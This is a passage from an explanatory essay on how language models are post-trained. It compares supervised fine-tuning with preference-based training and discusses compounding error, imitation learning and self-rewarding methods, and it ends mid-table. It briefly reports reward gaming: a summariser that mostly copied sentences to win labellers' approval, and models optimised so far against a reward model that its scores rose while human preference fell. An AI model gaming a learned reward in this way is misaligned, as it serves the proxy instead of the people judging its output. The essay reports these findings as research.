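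The 77% is good evidence for learning a standard from people instead of using a related metric. Both models learned by reinforcement learning and differed in the reward, so the result is not evidence against SFT on demonstrations. On this task, 5,000 human choices worked about as well as 20,000, and collecting them during training made no clear difference.

Summarisation, the team's other task, exposed a weakness in the first premise. After the model was trained on 60,000 choices, labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those of an SFT baseline 97% of the time, and to the human-written references 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and labellers slightly preferred a trivial method that copied the first three sentences. Copying did make the summaries accurate: 26 of 30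 Reddit summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 of 30 from the SFT baseline. Still, the researchers concluded that the labellers whose choices trained the model were not judging quality as the team understood it, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues addressed this by training the labellers, answering their questions and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers. They collected about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred to the references about 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length. Length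 explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

This is much closer to a test of SFT, but the SFT models had worse data. They learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the other models also benefited from thousands of hours of carefully supervised labelling. The researchers say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result therefore shows that comparisons can improve on ordinary demonstrations found online, but not what the same labellers could have achieved by writing summaries.

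*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method from summaries to general requests. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 at 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's output in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

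Those figures do not isolate the effect of preference labels, because GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against OpenAI's SFT baseline is more relevant, but it does not isolate the effect either. The baseline learned only from demonstrations, while InstructGPT also learned from comparisons and trained on its own outputs. The two models therefore differed in the kind of label, the amount of human work and the source of the training text.

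### Why a judge might be easier to learn

None of these experiments explains why a learned judge should help. The third premise offers an explanation based on the generation-verification gap. People may find it easier to choose a joke than to write one, but the premise is about a gap in models, which might learn to judge from fewer examples than they need to learn to write.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility by asking why online preference training, in which a reward model scores the language model's new responses, usually works better than offline DPO, even when both start from the same comparisons. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no human judgements beyond those in the comparisons, and it may lose some of the information in them.

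Their first theorem shows when the detour should make no difference. Any language model π̂ can also act as a judge by scoring each response with its log probability, log π̂(y | x). Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the judges of this kind. The comparisons will then pick out the same π̂ whether training treats it as a writer or a judge. The second stage of online training looks for a writer π that maximises the average reward of its own responses plus its entropy H(π), a term that favours spreading probability across responses. With π̂ as the judge, this objective is

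average of log π̂(y | x) + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

The right-hand side is zero if π equals π̂ and negative otherwise. Reinforcement learning therefore returns π̂, the model that offline training would have found directly. A second theorem extends the result to DPO and the usual penalty for moving away from a starting model, if the network can represent the ideal solution. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation and hold for any number of comparisons.

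The team then tried to reproduce these conditions using Stiennon's summarisation data and the Pythia family of language models. Online and offline training used the same SFT checkpoint, comparisons and DPO loss. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results. Despite the theorems, online training beat offline training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and the advantage stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

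Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations and found reasons to doubt that any of them was sufficient.

| Proposed reason for the online advantage | Why it seems insufficient |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own samples is inherently more useful | The feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same old comparisons, so it adds no human information |
| Offline training fails to keep the model close enough to its starting point | Both versions used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained |
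| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both versions used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the online data barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | An online round still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needed explaining |

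In the test of varied data, online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO when the stored pairs already came from that model. Online training showed a gain when it started from the DPO model instead. The source of the stored responses therefore affected the size of the advantage but could not account for all of it.

A reward model that gives a whole response one score predicted held-out comparisons better than a model that had to express its judgement as a sum of token probabilities, even though both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. The better predictors were also better at choosing the best of many new summaries.

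The team's hypothesis is that the judge is simpler to learn than the writer. Judging a route through a maze, for example, only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while writing one requires the right turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model can learn the simple test from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the writers that do well by some simple test, which are a small part of all possible writers. DPO has to express its judgement through token probabilities, so it has to learn the more complicated writer from the start.

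A third theorem makes this precise. If training searches only a limited set of simple judges, the online procedure finds the same model as maximum likelihood would if it could search only the writers optimal for those judges. The theorem again assumes that the network can represent the relevant solutions. One experiment suggests that real reward models can be simple for summaries, though the theorem does not prove this. A reward model much smaller than the writer picked the writer's best summary almost as well as one the same size as the writer, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

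The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should disappear if judging becomes as hard as writing, and the team tested this with two tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which take very little planning. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the team replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that rewards words appearing in the same order as in the reference. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model would need to know the reference for each post, and could then simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement, but another pass of offline training did, so the model still had room to improve.

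These results fit the hypothesis well, but the two-word test has another possible explanation. Such short summaries leave little room for one poor choice to lead to another, so an explanation based on accumulating errors would predict the same result. The ROUGE-L test does not have this problem, because its summaries were not cut to two words. Swamy and colleagues are cautious, describing theirs as the hypothesis they found the least evidence against.

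Their experiments compare online with offline preference training. The results support the third premise for summaries and help explain why a separate judge can be useful. Every model began with SFT and then learned from comparisons, so the experiments do not compare SFT with preference training and cannot show that demonstrations are insufficient. The researchers do expect a similar argument to apply to SFT, and they cite other work in its favour.

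It is also uncertain whether a simple model could judge humour or empathy. A reader may need to understand a joke about a particular office using most of the knowledge its writer used. If so, a model might gain little from learning to judge such jokes before learning to write them, even if people still find them easier to judge than to write.

### Surpassing the demonstrators

By this argument, a learned judge removes the ceiling that demonstrators place on a model's performance. Verma describes this ceiling as a direct consequence of imitation, since a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly can match them but not surpass them. Such a model should win half the time in a blind comparison with the demonstrators' work.

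The summarisation results fit this pattern, with the SFT model's 43% below the halfway mark and the feedback-trained model's 61% above it. An SFT model could still pass the halfway mark, though. If many people write demonstrations and each makes different mistakes, the most likely wording may avoid most of them, so a model that always chooses it could outperform a typical writer. Developers can also raise the standard of the demonstrations by hiring better writers or using a stronger model. The Reddit users had set a fairly low standard, as they were writing quick summaries of their own posts rather than trying to produce the best summaries they could. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave full marks to 23% of their summaries, compared with 45% for the largest feedback-trained model.

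Optimising against a learned judge also improves quality only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimisation they liked them less, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. The model can therefore surpass its demonstrators only while the judge still assesses its outputs correctly.

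Preference training is also limited by the starting model, since it mostly selects among things the model can already write. Verma found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

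## Multi-step coherence: long texts and long conversations

In most of the experiments on hard-to-define metrics, people judged one short response at a time. A story of several thousand words or a conversation of thirty turns can fail even if each part would pass on its own, because the parts also have to fit together.

Coherence within a text concerns facts, plot and voice. A character who loses her left hand in the first chapter should not have both hands in the fourth. A threatening letter should have some consequence, and a dry narrator should not start gushing for no reason. In a conversation, coherence concerns goals, commitments and repair. Suppose the user whose dog died says he wants to write a eulogy. Ten turns later, the model should still be helping him write it, and if it promised short replies, they should still be short. If it gets the dog's name wrong and the user objects,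 it should apologise and use the right name from then on.

The argument that SFT cannot teach coherence has nothing to do with taste. It would apply even to a task with one correct answer on which everybody agreed:

1. During SFT, the model predicts each token from a prefix (the text so far) that somebody else wrote.
2. In use, the model continues its own text, which contains mistakes that the examples lack.
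3. The model does worse after such a mistake, so one mistake leads to more.
4. Therefore errors grow faster than the text does, and demonstrations cannot prevent it.

### Unfamiliar prefixes

The first premise follows from the SFT loss. The second is also safe, since no model copies its examples perfectly.

Suppose a conversation is about a dog called Biscuit, and the model calls it Bailey in its fourth reply. The fifth reply then has to continue a conversation that contains both names. If every demonstration uses the right name throughout, none of them shows how to continue after a wrong one. The model might pick either name, treat Bailey as a second dog, or notice the mistake and correct it. The mistake can also affect what the user writes next. A user who has just read the wrong name may reply curtly, and the demonstrations may contain no curt users.

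The third premise is less certain. Pretraining text includes many examples of people correcting themselves, so a model may be able to recover from mistakes even if its demonstrations never show it. Recovery is also easier in a conversation than in a long text. A chatbot can say "Sorry, I meant Biscuit", but a model writing a novel can't interrupt chapter four to correct a mistake in chapter one.

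### What one mistake in a hundred costs

The importance of recovery is easy to calculate. Suppose a text has 100 steps, which could be sentences or turns, and a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each one. If it recovers immediately, every step has the same 1% chance of being bad, and the expected number of bad steps is 1. If it never recovers, step t is good only if all the steps up to and including t went well, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of bad steps is then

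Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

The table adds an intermediate case, in which a model that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step.

| Recovery after a mistake | 1% error, 100 steps | 0.1% error, 100 steps | 0.1% error, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 bad step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% chance at each step | 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Never | 37 | 4.9 | 19 |

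Doubling the length roughly doubles the damage if the model can recover, but nearly quadruples it if the model cannot. Strictly speaking, compounding error means this faster growth. Even if the model recovers immediately, a 100-step text has a 63% chance of at least one mistake, compared with 10% for a 10-step text. So finding more contradictions in long stories than in short ones is not evidence of compounding.

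*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general version of this calculation. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations its expert meets, its expected number of mistakes over T steps in its own situations can be as high as T²ε. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the bound is 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so it rules nothing out. This is the worst case, but in some problems mistakes do grow quadratically with T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict the next symbol from the correct previous one, much as in SFT. At a 1% error rate, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 symbols when the model has to use its own previous symbol instead.

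### Corrections in the learner's own situations

The second of these papers introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on those demonstrations. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on these corrections together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The researchers keep the version that does best on held-out tests. Early learners may reach situations that a better one never would, so the expert can take some of the steps itself in the first rounds.

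For the conversation about Biscuit, an expert would read the model's fourth reply, which uses the wrong name, and write the fifth reply as a careful person would. This would give the model an example of how to correct its own mistake.

Ross and colleagues prove a bound with u·T·ε in place of T²ε. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most about 5 to the total cost, apart from a small extra term. If even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than T²ε. Learners trained with this method drove a kart in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros. better than learners trained with earlier approaches.

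### When the quadratic penalty disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation from fixed data need not suffer quadratic growth under conditions that look much like ordinary SFT. For years, the earlier results had usually been taken to mean that such imitation does suffer this growth and that interaction with the expert cures it. The new result requires training with the log loss, which SFT uses. The policy class, meaning the set of behaviours the model can represent with some setting of its parameters, must contain the expert's behaviour. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as current language models do.

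The classical calculation holds the error rate per step fixed as the text gets longer. Foster and his co-authors instead treat each demonstration as one sample from a distribution over whole texts. Under their conditions, the gap between the learned distribution and the true one shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, whatever their length. A longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the text grows.

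Suppose some number of demonstrations reduces the chance of any departure from the expert to 10% per text. The error rate per step is then about 0.105% for a 100-step text and 0.053% for a 200-step text. Even if the model never recovers from a departure, it loses on average about 5 steps of the shorter text and 10 of the longer one, or 5% of each.

The proof also shows why learning from the expert's prefixes need not hurt the learner. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, their texts are identical. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them is writing, so the expert's texts show how often the learner's own texts will depart from the expert's choices.

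How far the result goes depends on how the task is scored and on whether the expert's behaviour varies.

| | Expert always acts the same way | Expert's behaviour varies |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded score for the whole text | Demonstrations needed do not grow with length | Demonstrations needed do not grow with length, but accuracy improves more slowly as they are added |
| A separate score at every step | Demonstrations needed grow in proportion to length | Demonstrations needed can grow with the square of length |

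Human writers belong in the right-hand column, because the same person would not write the same story twice. The quadratic growth in the bottom right cell therefore matters for language. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training cannot remove this growth in general either, so under their three conditions, no interactive method beats fixed demonstrations on some tasks. The growth is only proportional if no single step can change the final result by much.

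In their experiments, they trained an imitator from scratch with the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. They varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider. The performance gap between imitator and expert did not grow noticeably with episode length in either task, and it shrank slightly in Beamrider. It grew a little in a simple driving task.

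The only language task was less favourable. A small version of GPT-2 had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. This is a crude model of coherence, since the text must later resolve each open bracket, much as a story must resolve the threatening letter. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall rose with length. The researchers attribute this to the task needing a more complex expert as the sequence gets longer, and a measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. That explanation is reasonable, but novels also seem to get harder to plan as they get longer, so they may have the same problem.

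### When the model cannot match its examples

All of this assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert. When none does, which is called misspecification, the error grows with length again. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the trained model with the best model in its class, using the squared distance from the expert's distribution over whole texts. They show that next-token training can multiply the best achievable distance by a factor proportional to the text's length H. If the best model is at distance 0.001, then, ignoring constants, training can pick one at distance 0.1 for 100-step texts. At 1,000 steps, the trained model can be almost entirely different from the expert. More data does not help, because the problem is which model the loss selects.

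The log loss is part of the problem because it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a single token that the expert wrote. A model that is good overall can therefore score very badly because of rare tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this effect by mixing the expert's probabilities into the loss, but the dependence on length remains. They prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step can avoid the factor of H in general.

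The barrier is a worst-case result. It concerns models that, unlike language models, have separate parameters for each step. The mismatch between the model class and the expert in the construction is exponentially small. The barrier also applies to some interactive methods, including an older one by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for each step on situations the earlier policies produce. The paper leaves open whether other interactive methods can overcome it.

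Rohatgi's team also describe a method that avoids the growth using only fixed demonstrations, which complicates the case against fixed examples. It compares the probabilities that pairs of candidate models give to whole texts, instead of adding up losses token by token. The method needs far too much computation for practical use, and the team give evidence that no efficient method can do nearly as well, at least for a simplified kind of language model. Still, it shows that the demonstrations can contain enough information to avoid amplification, and that the difficulty lies in extracting it.

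### Which assumption fits language models

When people write the demonstrations, misspecification seems the better description. A small model cannot represent everything a skilled writer does. The writer also has information that the demonstration leaves out. A novelist may work from an outline, write the ending first and revise the opening to match. The model is trained only on the finished pages and has to produce them from left to right.

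*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this concern with evidence from outside language. It studies tasks where the learner sees less of the situation than its expert, and found that errors grew strongly with length when the learner imitated fixed data, and more weakly under DAgger. Foster's team had found little growth when the learner could match its expert. The 2025 paper therefore suggests that misspecification, rather than a shortage of data, may be the more basic reason errors grow with length.

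When another language model writes the demonstrations, the expert may well be within the learner's reach. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) created this situation by improving a small model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then using it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original. SFT on the expert's outputs matched the expert on every task, and training on the copy's own outputs was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. SFT fell well short of the expert when the demonstrations were outside the model's reach, such as bare solutions to the puzzles or outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

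Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, argue that misspecification is not a sufficient explanation, because training on the learner's own outputs often beats SFT in practice even when teacher and student share an architecture. They attribute the gap to noise in the teacher instead. In their model, the teacher takes a random wrong step with probability η, and the student's goal is to match the noise-free teacher. At η = 5%, about 1 in 170 demonstrations of 100 steps has no wrong steps, compared with about 1 in 28,500 demonstrations of 200 steps. They prove that the number of fixed demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with length, while the number of interactions needed with the same noisy teacher grows only polynomially.

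Their experiments fit the theory. They tested their interactive method on adding 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems. It did about as well as SFT when the teacher was clean and much better when the teacher was noisy. But the noise was severe. The first task used a 20% chance of corruption, and the second used a sampling temperature of 4, which makes a model's choice of words far more random than usual.

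The disagreement between the two teams is hard to settle because nobody can directly check whether a large network could reproduce a given writer. Sharing an architecture with the writer makes this plausible, but training may still not find the right parameters. Human demonstrations probably involve both problems, since people make slips and also know things the model does not.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

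The interactive method in both 2026 papers is on-policy distillation, or a variant of it. The student model writes a response, and a teacher model assigns a probability to it. Training minimises KL(π ‖ πₑ), the divergence of the student π from the teacher πₑ. Swamy and colleagues used the same objective for a language model acting as a judge, and here the teacher replaces the judge. The teacher need not have compared any responses, and the student receives no preference labels.

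Zhang and colleagues show how on-policy distillation can help a student that cannot copy its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by a compressed method in 99% of its responses and by plain working in about 1%, and the student can learn only the plain working. Among 1,000 demonstrations, only about ten are useful, and SFT trains mostly on the other 990. In on-policy distillation, the student writes plain solutions and the teacher scores them. If the teacher gives a correct solution a probability of 1% and a wrong one 0.01%, the correct one scores 100 times higher, even though the teacher would rarely write either.

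Zhang's team prove that the method works when the teacher's probabilities either agree with true quality or depart from it only in ways that the student cannot copy. It fails if the teacher gives high probability to bad responses that the student can write. For a story, a teacher might give high probability to a fluent paragraph that contradicts chapter one, and the student could certainly write one.

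Zhang's team prove this advantage for a single decision, with no later steps in which errors could build up, so it does not depend on length. If a model trained on its own outputs writes better long stories than an SFT model, compounding error is therefore only one possible reason, and misspecification is another. Misspecification should give the model an advantage even on single paragraphs, while compounding error should make the advantage grow as the text gets longer.

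### What this implies for preference labels

Compounding error is a reason to train the model on text it generates itself, but the feedback on that text can be an expert's corrections, a teacher model's probabilities or a reward model's scores.

Online reinforcement learning from preferences gives the model this practice, which may partly explain why it works well on long outputs. Offline DPO mostly does not, because the model still continues prefixes from stored responses.

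A preference label also gives little guidance on what to fix. If a judge prefers one thirty-turn conversation to another, the label does not show that the trouble began with a wrong name in the fourth reply. An expert who corrects a reply shows both where the model needed help and what it should have written. Judging each turn separately would narrow this gap but require many more judgements.

Comparisons help with long texts because a judge who has read a whole story can penalise a plot that never resolves, which may be hard to detect from the probability of any one sentence. But the judge has to remember chapter one while reading chapter nine, and then do the same for the other story. The generation-verification gap may be much smaller for consistency across 10,000 words than for a condolence note, and a hurried judge may reward the story with the better opening.

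Conversations add a further difficulty because the model writes only half of the text. To practice, it needs a person or a simulation to reply as a user would. Realistic replies matter most when users reveal their problem gradually, as in troubleshooting.

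## Is supervised fine-tuning enough when the examples are well chosen?

The summarisation experiments compared preference training with SFT on whatever summaries Reddit users had written. A fairer test of SFT would use carefully chosen examples. In the best-known attempt, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any preference training. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

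Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer better than or equal to the other system's in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained on human feedback), 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These results don't show what preference training would have added to LIMA, because none of the four systems used the same pretrained model. The only baseline that shared LIMA's pretrained model was a reproduction of Alpaca, which was trained on 52,000 demonstrations and usually did worse than LIMA.

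### A style the model already has

The researchers proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain this result. They suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. Pretraining data includes both brusque and kind condolences, so a few kind examples may be enough to teach the model which to write.

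This is the best case for SFT, and some of LIMA's other results support it. In tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT grading the responses, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades, while filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average by half a point on a six-point scale. The hypothesis also seemed to extend to conversation. Trained only on single exchanges, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. But these conversations averaged fewer than five turns, so they are weak evidence of coherence over thirty.

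The hypothesis is less convincing about the quality of answers within a style. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand and found that half were excellent and six failed. They also acknowledge that an unlucky sample can produce a weak response. LIMA had learned how an assistant writes, but its answers still varied in quality, and none of its 1,000 training examples compared one of its answers with another.

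Since then, the hypothesis has held up better for style than for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes from earlier work that much of the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues from its own results that differences in reasoning may go deeper. A textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still presents LIMA's lesson as sound. Developers have meanwhile moved towards combining SFT with reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues found that studies applying these methods between 2023 and 2025 increasingly used them together, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, describes SFT as a common warm-up for reinforcement learning. Most of this work concerns reasoning, code and tool use, so it is weak evidence about tone.

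### Copying ChatGPT's manner

An experiment from the same month as LIMA shows that a model can learn to imitate ChatGPT's style without gaining its factual knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after this training, compared with ChatGPT's score of 31.

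The researchers also measured style by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's. For reference, they compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After the most imitation data | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
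| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

On most of these measures, the imitator's answers resemble ChatGPT's almost as closely as ChatGPT's own answers resemble one another. The models also became less toxic as they copied more of ChatGPT's output. These results are encouraging for SFT if the quality a developer wants is a matter of style. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a developer with an equally capable pretrained model could easily copy another model's persona.

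But these are fairly shallow measures. A model that answered everything with a list would score 100% on the first row, even if it gave five coping strategies to a user whose dog had just died and who needed comfort. Empathy requires noticing what the user needs and humour requires a good idea, but a model can learn to sound empathetic or funny without either. The same ratings also cast some doubt on LIMA's human comparisons, since crowd workers in both studies could mistake a confident manner for a good answer.

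Imitation did improve accuracy when the data was narrow enough. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples resembling Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. A developer who wants one particular skill may therefore get much of it from demonstrations focused on that skill.

### Judgements hidden in demonstrations

ChatGPT had been trained on human preferences, so models trained to imitate it learned a style that those preferences had helped to shape. LIMA's data also contained human judgements. The team took the top-voted answer to each Stack Exchange question, provided it had a score of at least 10, and picked the fiction by hand from highly upvoted posts. During training, the model's predictions of held-out text got worse while its answers got better. The team therefore also chose which version of the model to keep by looking at answers to 50 prompts.

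A model fine-tuned on samples that a judge picked as the best of many has learned "from demonstrations alone" if the phrase describes the training method, but not if it describes where the standard came from. The selected samples encode the judge's preferences, so calling this SFT on demonstrations alone would be misleading.

It is less clear whether SFT is enough when a student model copies a preference-trained teacher. The student's developer needs no comparisons, so SFT may well be enough for that developer, but the teacher's training still depended on comparisons that someone else collected. *Deep Research* describes two common ways of building SFT data without human writers. One copies successful attempts by stronger models such as GPT-5, and the other repeatedly fine-tunes a model on data it has produced itself.

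Of the ways to get well-chosen examples, editing most clearly counts as demonstration. An editor who replaces a list of coping strategies with "I'm so sorry. What was your dog's name?" has written a new example for the model to learn from. The editor's taste decides what changes, but nobody has to rank two responses. If the developer also kept the original draft, the two versions would form a preference pair, but only the edited version is used in SFT.

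### Ten replies and one winner

How much does it matter that the training examples leave out the worse replies? Suppose a model answers "My dog died yesterday" with a list of advice 60% of the time, a plain condolence 30% of the time, and a condolence with a question about the dog 10% of the time. A judge ranks the condolence with a question highest and the list lowest. For each of many similar messages, the developer samples ten replies and keeps the one the judge ranks highest, then runs SFT on the kept replies.

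The probability that at least one of the ten replies contains the question is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The list wins only if all ten replies are lists, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If SFT reproduces the winners' proportions exactly, the model changes as follows.

| Reply | At the start | After one round | After a second round with new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of advice | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
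| Plain condolence | 30% | 34.3% | 0.003% |
| Condolence with a question | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% |

SFT nearly eliminated the lists without training on any rejected replies. It can move a model towards a judge's preferences as decisively as preference training can. After two rounds, it had also removed almost all the variety.

The nine rejected replies would still have helped, mainly by showing where the winner differed from them. Suppose the winner is "I'm so sorry. What was your dog's name?" and one of the losers is "I'm so sorry. Here are five ways to cope with grief". SFT trains on every token of the winner, including the apology, even though the apology isn't why it won. The model has to learn from many winners that the question mattered more. In the DPO loss, the apology has the same probability in both replies because it follows the same prompt, so its terms cancel and only the text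 after it affects the loss. The batch would supply nine such pairs, or 45 if the judge had ranked all ten replies.

Rejected replies also carry a risk. A training objective that pushes bad replies down can keep improving without limit as their probabilities approach zero, and this can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the filtered alternative as

maximise Σ μ(y) · R(y) · log π(y), over responses with positive reward R

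where μ is the distribution that the responses came from. This objective has an upper limit, so training is safer. But without negative examples the model has an incentive to stay closer to μ, which limits its progress before the developer has to draw new samples. *Agent Q* (2024) reported that filtering followed by SFT tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly for reasoning, and largely found the same in its own experiments.

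### SFT as a floor under the reward

SFT on selected responses mathematically resembles reinforcement learning. According to Jiang and colleagues, Qin and Springenberg (2025) interpret SFT on curated data as maximising a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective with a sparse reward, which few responses earn.

To see where such a bound comes from, let R(y) be 1 if the judge keeps a response and 0 otherwise, and let q be the model that wrote the samples. For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Setting z to π(y)/q(y) gives

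average of R(y) under π = average under q of R(y) · π(y)/q(y) ≥ average under q of R(y) · [1 + log(π(y)/q(y))]

The left side is what reinforcement learning maximises, apart from any penalty. On the right, training can change only the average of R(y) · log π(y), which is the SFT objective on the kept responses. Reducing the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the reward.

The bound is exact when π equals q and can become loose as π moves away from q. Suppose the judge keeps two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver, equally often. A model that always writes the river gets the full reward, but its SFT loss is infinite because it gives the weaver no probability. SFT penalises a model for leaving out anything the judge kept, while the reward alone does not. This may be an advantage of SFT for open requests. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving the kept examples different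 weights.

### Practising against oneself

All of this needs a judge, which self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is meant to avoid. It treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the model as the rejected one, then applies DPO. This seems to supply the labelled mistakes that demonstrations lack.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of this method makes exactly the same update as SFT on average. The method adds a push against the model's own samples to the SFT update, and that push averages out to zero. Suppose the model gives reply A a probability of 0.7 and reply B 0.3. It samples A 70% of the time, and pushing A down lowers A's score by 0.3 units. It samples B 30% of the time, and pushing B down raises A's score by 0.7 units. Since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7, the two effects cancel. The same holds for any number of replies, because their probabilities always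 add up to one and every sample is pushed down with equal weight.

The result holds for any model, but only on average and for the linear version. The original SPIN uses DPO's nonlinear loss, which weights pairs unequally, so the terms need not cancel. But it still assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's own reply, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. The theorem suggests that contrasting demonstrations with the model's own samples adds nothing unless something distinguishes the good samples from the bad.

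### Rewards made from demonstrations

Two methods from 2025 get that distinction from the demonstrations themselves. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first run SFT, then score each new response by how much more likely SFT has made it:

r(x, y) = log [π_SFT(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

Here π_base is the pretrained model. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the SFT model on its own outputs with this reward. The optimum formula from the first section shows the effect. Suppose SFT raised the probability of a condolence fourfold, from 5% to 20%, and that of a list of advice twofold, from 20% to 40%. With β at 0.5 and the SFT model as the starting point, the ratio of condolences to lists is multiplied by (4/2)², or 4, and goes from 1:2 to 2:1. The method moves the model further in the direction SFT moved it. It would exaggerate a bad habit too, so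 the team warns that poor demonstrations or an overfitted SFT model weaken the reward.

They ran SFT on 326,000 examples. For the second stage, they used prompts from another data set but not its preference labels. The average below covers instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares chat responses.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Average score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
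|---|---|---|---|
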